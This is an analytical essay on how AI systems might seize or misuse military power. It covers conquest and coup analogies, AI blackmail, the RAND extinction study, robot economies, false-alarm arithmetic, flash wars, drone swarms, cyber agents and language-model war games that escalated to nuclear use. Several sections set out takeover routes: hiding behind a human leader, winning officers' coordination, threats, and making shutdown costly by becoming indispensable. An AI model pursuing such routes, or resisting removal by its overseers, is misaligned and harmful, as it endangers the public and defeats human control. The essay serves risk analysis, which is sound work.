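Kokotajlo's essay uses three early sixteenth-century conquerors as evidence. It describes how one of them, Hernán Cortés, landed in Yucatan in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had over 200,000. Cortés made allies of peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage, lost the capital in an uprising, and came back. For the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors,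 against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs.

The Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that won, or half that at the upper estimate of the army's size. The whole force had grown at least 160-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months. Cortés could land with a force weaker than the empire's because he needed only enough strength at each stage to win the next ally.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, seized him at their meeting, and gave orders through him and later through other puppets. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque captured enough ports around the Indian Ocean to give Portugal a hold on the region's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons.

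Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, and he thinks the conquerors' strategic and diplomatic advantage came from experience. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk on the same cases, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror beats rivals one at a time, and some become allies, with or without a fight. For AI, he imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. Better software for drones, missile defence, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough, without new physical technology.

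The usual objection is that smallpox and other Old World diseases killed vast numbers of people in the Americas. One reader of the essay thought these epidemics had made native societies easy to conquer. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, that it also struck his allies, and that he still had to fight his way back in against a huge army. Pizarro did arrive during a plague and a civil war. Afonso had neither to help him, though he took ports and did not conquer the empires behind them. Kokotajlo accepts that if disease did matter, the lesson would be narrower: a small group with a moderate advantage can win in times of general disruption. That lesson would still be relevant, since an AI might act during a war or pandemic it did not cause.

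The Spaniards' reliance on local allies supports Kokotajlo's point that a conqueror can borrow most of his army, but it also makes "500 men defeated an empire" a misleading summary. Commenters on his talk noted that the Spaniards mostly left native power structures in place in the first years and collected tribute through local elites, so one empire took over from another. Direct control took far longer. Spanish dominance in Peru was complete only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933.

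No empire has ever conquered the whole world, which suggests that each conquest doesn't always make the next one easier. One commenter observed that large premodern empires seem to have peaked at around 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, but their empire split within a generation. Kokotajlo answered that distance, language and weakening loyalty make large empires harder to hold. An AI that can copy itself and talk to every province at once would have less trouble with distance and language, but it is unclear whether its copies would stay loyal to each other.

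An AI would also lack several advantages that Cortés had. His men could live off local food and could have stayed in Mexico indefinitely without supplies from Spain, whereas an AI would need a working electricity grid from the start. The Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans, while people today have been arguing about AI takeover for decades and have AI tools of their own. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, joined a human captain whose wish for land and gold they could understand. Fewer people would knowingly follow an AI against their own government, so it would probably have to hide behind a human leader, which would be hard to keep up over several years of war.

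### What coups add

Coup plotters get a state's armed forces to obey someone new instead of defeating them. An AI with few weapons of its own would have to do something closer to a coup than to a conquest.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and interviewed participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever most others will do, rather than a small battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election among officers. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces part of the argument to work on common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that the others know.

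A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose an officer gains 2 if he backs a coup that succeeds and loses 8 if he backs one that fails. If he stays out he loses 3 in a purge when the coup succeeds, and nothing when it fails. Where p is the chance of success,

joining is worth 2p − 8(1 − p) = 10p − 8, and staying out is worth −3p.

The officer should join the plot if he thinks its chance of success is above 8/13, or about 62 per cent. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 50 to 70 per cent changes his decision, even if the plot has gained no soldiers. If other officers reason the same way, they will join too, which makes the higher estimate correct.

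In the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's (2017) review of Singh's book. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plot in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and called off the attack on the parliament.

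Singh also found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. Generals have connections and influence, and can make a coup look settled before it starts, whereas coups by junior officers are harder and more likely to turn bloody. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, similarly argues that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often. In his model, an actor's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre, and numbers alone add nothing. Under that model, Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would have little weight in a coup unless some of them worked beside people who give orders.

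Capozza has an unusual explanation for why about half of coups succeed. He argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept much more than how strong governments are. If he is right, the rate for coups should not be applied to an AI, which might accept more risk or less. A patient AI might wait until it was nearly certain to win, while one that expected its developers to replace it next month might try with a 5 per cent chance.

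The evidence has gaps. Orbach objects that Singh's data start in 1950, leaving out important European, Chinese and Japanese coups, and that seven of the eight cases Singh studied closely come from Ghana. Sutton, in a review for Australian Outlook, called the data uniformly strong. Orbach also doubts Singh's conclusion that ideology hardly matters. The plot against Hitler in July 1944 collapsed once officers learned that he was alive, because nobody believed the army would turn on him. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers had a real chance until the emperor, whom Japanese soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down.

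If officers follow whoever they expect to win, they might obey an AI they detest. But a belief that no machine may command an army could work as the emperor's order did, by making each officer confident that the others would refuse to obey one. An AI could get around this by letting a human leader give the orders.

Information may also be harder to control now than in the period Singh studied. In 2016, coup plotters in Turkey seized a major television station and announced that they had won. President Erdogan then spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. An AI that ran many channels at once would be better placed than those officers, but it would need to control nearly every channel.

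Some coups involve no visible force. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* mentions Thailand's coup of 2014, in which no tanks appeared, and Turkey's "e-coup" of 2007, when the army posted a commentary on its website. Neither army needed to show force because everyone already knew what it could do.

A coup captures one country, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an AI had a 50 per cent chance of taking each of them, independently, its chance of taking all nine would be 1 in 512. At 90 per cent each, it would be 39 per cent. The outcomes would not be independent, since one success might give the AI resources for the next or put the other eight countries on guard. An AI might also stop at one nuclear state and use its arsenal to deter the others.

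### Blackmail

A threat can work without military superiority, because its targets may give in even if they do not expect to lose a war. They weigh the harm they expect from refusing against the harm from giving in. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an AI can and will carry out an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss from refusing is 20,000 deaths. If the AI asks only that one data centre stay switched on, many governments would be tempted to agree to this first demand.

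For a threat to work, the target has to know about it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after others learn of them, from covert ones, which others could neutralise if they knew. A nuclear arsenal is public, and threatening to use it can make an opponent back down. A drone swarm hidden in an AI company's warehouse is covert, because the state would seize it if it found out. Pimpale thinks that usually only states can hold public capabilities, and that covert ones tend to cause more harm because their owners can benefit from them only by using them.

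This makes blackmail difficult for an escaped AI. As soon as it makes a demand, people know it exists and start looking for it. It would need a weapon that they could not find or disable in time, and Pimpale's argument suggests that such weapons mostly belong to governments. An AI that already had influence over a nuclear state's decisions would be in a much better position to make threats.

The AI's own needs limit what it can threaten. It runs on electricity, which comes from power stations that need fuel, spare parts and staff. Its chips wear out, and replacing them takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. If it carried out a threat to bring down civilisation, it would therefore destroy itself too, and its opponents would know that. It could instead threaten a distant city and spare its own suppliers, but it would still need those suppliers to keep working afterwards.

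This limit could be weaker for an AI that did not mind being destroyed, because its threats against everyone would be more believable. Pimpale notes that terrorists and some dictators are undeterred by the prospect of retaliation because they care neither for their own lives nor for their people's. The limit could also be weaker for an AI with backups in many countries, which would have less to lose from a strike on any one data centre. However, a general collapse would stop the backups too.

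### What it would take to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer of RAND, working with an engineer and a mathematician, studied the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as success. They examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

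Their standard, human extinction, was very demanding. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 of 8 billion people, an attack would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, since survivors scattered in tiny groups might never find each other.

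The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war: a government might build AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI might take control of the weapons systems without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in human extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. Vold and Harris came to much the same view.

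He sounds more worried about disease in Scientific American, where he calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, than in the full report. According to passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report could not determine whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out. In both accounts, the main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

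The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the team's hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat, although it says AI's role is unclear because anyone with enough factories and secrecy could attempt the same thing. The AI would need a chemical industry, so a defence ministry that guarded every missile and bomb could miss the threat entirely.

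According to the study, an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

a) the aim of causing it, because none of the scenarios could plausibly happen by accident;

b) control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;

c) the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;

d) the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

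Only the second of these has much to do with weapons. The report also considered combinations of threats. A disease would not have to kill as many people if nuclear strikes hit the places where survivors had gathered, and a small remaining population might die out in the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly objected that the study tested the wrong thing, since an AI could take control while killing far fewer people, as the Observatory's Rotterdam example suggests. It also saw no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. A commenter defended RAND on both points, arguing that it had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that its critics ought to offer a strategy that would work. Both sides have a case, because the study is good evidence that the world's nuclear arsenals would not kill everyone but poor evidence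 about whether an AI could take over.

### Factories before extinction

RAND's fourth condition has led some writers to make the stronger claim that an AI would have to build a robot economy before it killed everyone. To keep running without human repair crews, it would need machines that can generate power, mine ore, make chips, repair equipment and build more machines. The Sociable reports that RAND judged a sufficiently deadly pandemic would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI depends on.

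The claim does not fully cover an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. RAND's study suggests that even this AI would need to keep operating for some time, because it would still have to reach the survivors. But it could kill billions of people without robots, even if it failed to kill everyone.

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo discussed how long such an economy would take to build. He expects superintelligent systems, or the companies that own them, to buy or partner with car factories, because cars and robots use similar components and the world already makes millions of cars a year. The factories would make humanoid robots, mining and construction robots, vehicles and machine tools. At first, people would do most of the work. Millions might take jobs in special economic zones, where an AI would watch through each worker's phone and explain where every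 part goes.

Later the robots would build more robots. Going from 1 million robots to 5 billion, about the number of working-age people, would be a 5,000-fold increase, which takes a little over 12 doublings. That would take about 12 years if the number doubled every year, about a year if it doubled every month, and less than six months if it doubled every two weeks. An AI could probably manage with far fewer than 5 billion, because it would not have to feed, house or entertain anyone.

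Kokotajlo thinks a fully automated economy could in principle double every few weeks, and possibly every few hours, because grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, and algae double in hours. He offers this as an upper limit, but it is a very loose one. An automated economy would need to build complex things like chip factories, and the growth of grass and algae doesn't show that any particular machine can copy itself quickly. His comparison with wartime factory conversion is more useful because governments have done it, though it took them years and they had the staff and suppliers of a working economy.

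Chips are probably the hardest part. Crude robots can dig and carry, but they still need processors, and so do the systems that steer them. An AI might get by with older, slower ways of making chips that need fewer specialised suppliers. It might also rely for a while on equipment people left behind, since solar panels last for decades and warehouses hold plenty of spare parts. But it would take a large risk if it killed its repair crews before it knew that their replacements worked.

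All this would be hard to hide, which was Lee's objection to secret arms factories. But a robot economy need not be secret if people want one. Kokotajlo expects great pressure to build it, because whoever does so first would gain huge economic and military advantages. People might pay for the factories, defend them from saboteurs and complain about delays. An AI willing to wait could achieve the fourth aim in the table, outlasting people, without using weapons against anyone.

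### Fighting back

The force an AI needs also depends on what people are willing to do to stop it, and stopping it does more damage the further it has spread. When the system runs in one company's data centre, staff can switch off the machines and lose only some work. Once it has copies in many countries, the remaining ways to stop it also seriously harm people.

A worldwide internet shutdown would stop a rogue AI's copies from coordinating, but it would also disrupt payments, deliveries, hospitals and communication among the people leading the response. Rival governments would all have to take part, and the copies would keep running on any machine that still had power. Cutting the electricity would stop the copies that didn't have their own generators or solar panels, but a long blackout would kill people by disrupting water, heating and medical care. Air strikes on data centres would be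 more selective if anyone knew which ones to hit, but some would be in nuclear-armed countries. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can damage electronics over a very wide area, so it could disable hospital equipment as well as the AI's servers.

An AI could deter people from removing it without owning a weapon, if removing it would do more harm than they were willing to accept. It could increase that harm by being useful, as hospitals, power grids and armies came to rely on it.

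That is a reason to act early. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Pimpale summarises it, argues that countries would attack a rival's AI project before it could give that rival a decisive advantage. Such projects are currently vulnerable to hacking and physical attack. The argument is about rival states, but the same vulnerability would help people against an AI that had not yet left its data centre. It would help them much less if they had to agree on a response while each suspected the others of using the emergency to get ahead.

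Some people conclude that the defence will need armed AI. They argue that if a hostile system can plan and attack in seconds, officers who take hours to approve a response will lose, and that only machines could intercept thousands of drones at once. AI tools gave Hugging Face's defenders much of their speed in July 2026, though those tools analysed records and had no weapons. Kokotajlo's essay also supports this view. It considers a world full of lesser AIs under human control, where a takeover might succeed if one AI were slightly better than the others. Stronger defenders would narrow that advantage.

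The trouble is that an armed defender is also an armed AI. Suppose a rogue system would win 10 per cent of the time against people without armed AI and 4 per cent of the time against people with it. Suppose also that the defending AI has an 8 per cent chance of turning on its owners, and always wins if it does. The total risk is then

8% + (92% × 4%) = 11.7%,

which is worse than having no armed AI. The two policies break even when the chance of betrayal is 6.25 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure the real ones. They do show that the case for arming the defence rests on how far people can trust the defender, and a very dangerous attacker makes that case stronger only if the defender does not share its faults. Much of the benefit might come from systems too limited to betray anyone, such as software that tracks incoming drones and cannot plan a campaign.

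## Could an AI of limited ability cause a catastrophe if it controlled weapons?

An AI too limited to deliberately turn against people could still kill a great many of them by mistake. If it controlled weapons that were destructive enough, it would only have to fire them at the wrong time. Takeover plausibly does require high capability, since a program that cannot plan could hardly govern people or defeat their attempts to remove it.

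In an accident, software does something nobody wanted, such as reporting an attack that isn't happening. In escalation, two sides keep responding to each other's moves until they are in a war neither would have chosen at the start. In misuse, the software works as intended and a person uses it to kill. None of these requires an AI with aims of its own.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) describe several ways a nuclear war could start. A state might attack on purpose because it believes AI has given it an advantage. It might attack because its information is wrong. A third party might trick two rivals into fighting, or human and machine failures might combine to launch weapons without anyone making a properly informed decision.

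### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes they indicated four more launches. Relations between the two countries were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

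The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to judge the warning and report to his superiors, who would then inform the country's leaders. He had no power to launch anything himself. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

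Software doing Petrov's job would have forwarded the warning if it had been programmed to forward every warning the satellites rated as reliable. A better program could have checked the radar first, or applied Petrov's rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack. But its programmers would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have exploited it. Petrov could use his general understanding of how a nuclear war would probably begin. A more capable AI might have that understanding too, so low capability is part of the danger in this job.

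Even if software had replaced Petrov, his superiors would still have had to believe the warning before a war started, and they might have waited for the radar to confirm it. The risk grows when software takes over several steps in a row, because a sensor error can then lead to a missile launch without reaching anyone who has reason to doubt it.

The Soviet Union later automated part of this chain. Maas and colleagues describe a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which officers could switch on during a crisis. If its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it also lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a few people still involved. An error like the one in 1983 would not have been enough to trigger a launch, because the Kremlin could still communicate. A fault that cut communications and also looked like a nuclear attack to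 the sensors would have been more dangerous.

Maas and colleagues say few states seem interested in letting AI decide on a launch. They add that such an AI would be hard to train because militaries have few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers. But an AI can affect the decision without making it, for example by selecting the intelligence reports that a president reads or by running the power grid that supplies a command centre.

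### How often would a rare error happen?

Suppose a warning system checks for missiles once a second and raises one false alarm per million checks. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the system raises

31.5 million ÷ 1 million = about 31 false alarms a year.

If a human reviewer catches 99 per cent of the false alarms, about 0.3 a year still get through, or one every three years. The chance that at least one gets through in ten years is about 96 per cent. To reduce the rate to one every thousand years with the same reviewer, the software would have to raise no more than one false alarm per 315 million checks.

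These numbers are invented, and more would have to go wrong after a false alarm got past the reviewer before a war began. But the example shows that an error rate that would be excellent in most jobs can be far too high for this one.

A reviewer may also find it hard to keep catching 99 per cent of false alarms. If the reviewer catches only 90 per cent, about three get through every year. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms and never seen a real attack might also dismiss a real one. If the software improves until it raises an alarm only once in ten years, the reviewer may become too ready to accept what it reports, a tendency researchers call automation bias. MINT Lab's literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, cites a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that people overloaded with data end up approving one recommendation after another without properly judging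 them.

A second sensor can help far more than a reviewer if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose both sensors have the same error rate, and the system raises an alarm only when both report missiles in the same second. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on any check is one in a million times one in a million, or about one false alarm every 32,000 years.

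This figure is too optimistic, because a sensor error may last for some time. If each error lasts five minutes, errors on the two sensors would overlap about once every 53 years.

Errors with a shared cause are an even bigger problem. Suppose that 1 per cent of the first sensor's errors come from something that also fools the second, such as a fault in software that both use. Those errors alone produce 0.3 false alarms a year, which brings the rate back to about one every three years. Two AI models trained on the same images might not be independent, even if different companies built them. A satellite and a ground radar are a better pair because they work on different physical principles. But the radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so waiting for it uses up part of an intercontinental missile's flight time of about half an hour.

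Requiring both sensors to agree also makes missing a real attack more likely. If each detects 95 per cent of attacks, and their failures are independent, they will both detect only about 90 per cent of attacks. A government that feared a surprise attack might prefer to act on an alarm from either sensor, but it would then have about 63 false alarms a year instead of 31.

Adding an automated safety feature can also raise the overall risk by making a system more complicated and harder for its operators to understand. Maas and colleagues cite normal accident theory, which holds that chains of failures are inevitable in complex systems.

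### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict in which automated forces respond to each other so quickly that it escalates before people can stop it. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another.

Imagine that two countries have armed drones patrolling the same strait. Each fleet follows the rule that it must answer any attack at once with 1.5 times as much force. One drone misreads a radar echo and fires, and each reply then takes two seconds. After 20 replies, the force has grown to

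1.5^20 = about 3,300 times the original shot,

and only 40 seconds have passed. If an officer had to approve each reply and took ten minutes to do it, the same 20 replies would take more than three hours, which is long enough for the governments to telephone each other.

A flash war requires rules that make each reply larger than the last, and machines that follow those rules faster than people can intervene. If each fleet instead answered with 80 per cent of the force it had just met, the exchange would shrink to about 1 per cent of its original size after 20 replies, however fast the drones were. The machines would not have to be clever, because a few lines of code would be enough to run either fleet.

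The comparison with share trading has limits. Drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of ammunition. On the other hand, a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, while no neutral authority could switch off both fleets.

A fight between drones would probably have to draw in nuclear forces to become a catastrophe. Maas and colleagues explain that an attack on equipment serving both conventional and nuclear forces could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear ones, and that drones that were only tracking submarines could look like preparation for a first strike. A government that thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate would then be under pressure to use its missiles first. Fear of a rival's AI could create the same pressure even if the AI was much less capable than people believed.

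### Could drone swarms kill a million people?

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of connected events, that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. Nuclear arsenals can easily do this. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Another estimate is that a war with about a hundred bombs could damage harvests and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though some scientists dispute the climate models behind it. RAND questioned only whether a nuclear war could kill everyone.

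They think that autonomous weapons are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future unless they are combined with something more destructive. Money would not be the main obstacle. They discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned against such weapons, that small lethal drones might cost $100 each. If half of them succeeded and delivery doubled the price, killing 100,000 people would cost

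200,000 drones × $100 × 2 = $40 million.

On the same assumptions, killing a million people would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford. A single North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues therefore conclude that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction.

Their argument relies more on supply. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The civilian market was much larger, at about five million drones in 2020, so they accept that an attack on this scale could become feasible if commercial factories switched to making weapons.

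The number of drones is no longer a good reason to think that a swarm could not kill a million people. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both countries have made millions of small attack drones, although people have steered most of them remotely. Better reasons to doubt it are that small drones have short ranges, that defenders can jam them or shoot them down, and that someone would have to bring huge numbers of them close to several large populations.

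States that already have nuclear weapons also have little reason to use swarms this way. Maas and colleagues cite the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a swarm could do as much harm as the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb, but not as much as most modern nuclear weapons. Alexey Turchin, whom they also discuss, thinks swarms could become a global catastrophic risk if more advanced AI arrived late, drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind and armed forces adopted swarms as a strategic weapon. He suggests that drones might have to cost less than $1 each.

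Maas and colleagues worry about misuse in a few cases that researchers have hardly studied. A government might use autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide against its own people, which would not require getting past another country's defences. A group might also use drones to deliver weapons of mass destruction, but most of the danger would then come from what the drones carried.

### Weapons made of software

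A drone fleet that escaped its owners' control would soon need fuel, ammunition and repairs. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) therefore compare the loss of a single autonomous weapon to an industrial accident. They are more worried about AI agents that armed forces might build to plan and carry out cyber attacks without human help. Such an agent could copy itself and would need no ammunition.

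They expect governments to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the threat of cutting off essential services gives a state power over its rivals. A small country that could not afford nuclear weapons might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Competition could also push states to use agents before testing them properly. If an agent escaped and spread copies of itself around the world, defenders would have to find every copy and might never know whether they had succeeded.

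Dubber and Lazar stress that none of this needs superintelligence. Their best evidence is two much simpler programs, the malware WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes, and neither could adapt to what it found.

They answer three objections:

a) *The agents would be too unreliable to work without people.* Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in standard, labelled formats. They accept that some unreliability would remain.

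b) *Defenders would notice such large programs moving around.* They point to several breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes of data before anyone noticed.

c) *Governments could ban them.* They think a ban would be hard to verify, since a state cannot reveal the weaknesses it plans to exploit without making them useless. Code also spreads much more easily than nuclear material.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought that deciding what to do once inside a network was the weakest of the abilities it would need. The attack on Hugging Face makes that weakness look smaller, but the agents in that attack ran on OpenAI's computers. An agent that had to keep copies of itself running on stolen machines would face a harder problem, and Dubber and Lazar admit that slow connections between distant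 computers would limit what it could do.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. Dubber and Lazar use a broad definition of catastrophe, whose lower end includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed over 200,000 people. Maas and colleagues require a million deaths. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how many people an escaped agent might kill. WannaCry and NotPetya were very expensive but are known to have caused few deaths, if any. To kill millions, an agent would probably have to keep power or water off across large areas for weeks, even as engineers tried to restore them by hand.

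An agent that could do that would have to plan, adapt and hide, so it would no longer be an AI of very limited ability. This example better supports the claim that a catastrophe does not require superintelligence than the claim that it requires hardly any capability.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces might also ask a general-purpose model for advice during a crisis. Such a model can discuss strategy fluently but might still recommend a disastrous move. Researchers have studied this with war games in which language models play national leaders.

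In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models control several fictional countries. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models were from GPT-4's generation, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a larger test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their developers have since replaced all three with newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two players in each game led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

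Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it meant to do and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only its description. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one.

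The study's often-cited figure of 95 per cent appears in it twice, with different meanings. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. Signalling begins at a score of 125, when a country announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. It also includes moving weapons forward, testing one as a demonstration, and threatening the opponent's forces, all of which a country can do without attacking anyone.

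Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. He counts any action scoring 450 or more, where 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target. But two of the higher-scoring options are threats: demanding surrender while targeting major cities, and preparing a final strike as a last warning. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a weapon, so the true share may be a little lower than 95 per cent.

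The results for each model's 14 games were as follows.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war was much rarer than might be expected from the 95 per cent figure. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. It had still chosen multiple nuclear strikes in one case and a final warning in the other.

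GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of games without a fixed deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems cautious when tested in one kind of crisis may therefore not be cautious in another. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, however, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

No model ever made a concession, although the list of options included eight, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times. In one game Claude recognised that it was in an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still chose multiple nuclear strikes.

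### What these games can show

The rules of Payne's game encouraged this behaviour. The player who took the more extreme action gained territory, and the gain was larger when the two players' actions differed more. A lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities also had much less effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. Civilian deaths did not affect who won, although the game ended if both sides launched all-out attacks in the same turn.

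Some instructions pushed the models further. In one scenario, they read that hesitation would mean annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that launched a nuclear attack after reading this may have been following the story it was given. That would still be worrying in a real adviser, since a frightened government might describe a crisis in similar terms. But we can learn little from it about how often a model would recommend nuclear use if nobody had suggested it.

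Payne did not have people play the same game, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. Officers might also use nuclear weapons to win if they knew that no one would die. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence.

A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. MINT Lab's milder summary is that the two groups could look alike overall but differed on important actions. Payne and MINT Lab both report that the models' choices changed depending on how researchers presented the crisis.

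Payne thinks nobody is proposing that language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects armed forces to use AI for tasks such as choosing targets, judging the risk of escalation and communicating in a crisis. The important question is then what people do with the AI's advice, and games between two models cannot show this. An officer might immediately reject a reckless recommendation, or he might come to see a nuclear strike as a normal option because a system he trusted had listed it. According to MINT Lab's review, Karlan (2024) argues that people who rely on software they cannot understand may act against their own values while believing they are following them.

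This also affects the false-alarm calculation. The reviewer who catches 99 per cent of errors is useful because he can notice what the software missed. If the software sends him a confident explanation with every alarm, and he reads it before he looks at the radar, he is more likely to make the same mistake as the software.

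## What military power do AI systems hold today?

Armed forces use AI to summarise intelligence, suggest targets and steer drones through the last seconds of an attack. In most known cases a person still chooses what to attack. Narrow AI steers the drones, while the general-purpose models that headquarters staff use for advice have no reported control over weapons.

### Analysis and planning

Most people in the US military who use AI use it as office software. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by June, according to Constantin (2026) in The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports 1.7 million active users in August,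 more than 42 per cent of the "total defense population". They had built 100,000 custom agents. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week in September. On CNAS's figures, that is about half of everyone who could use it.

Rogelberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon has also claimed a 1,775 per cent increase in AI use (*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). This matches the rise from 80,000 users to 1.5 million.

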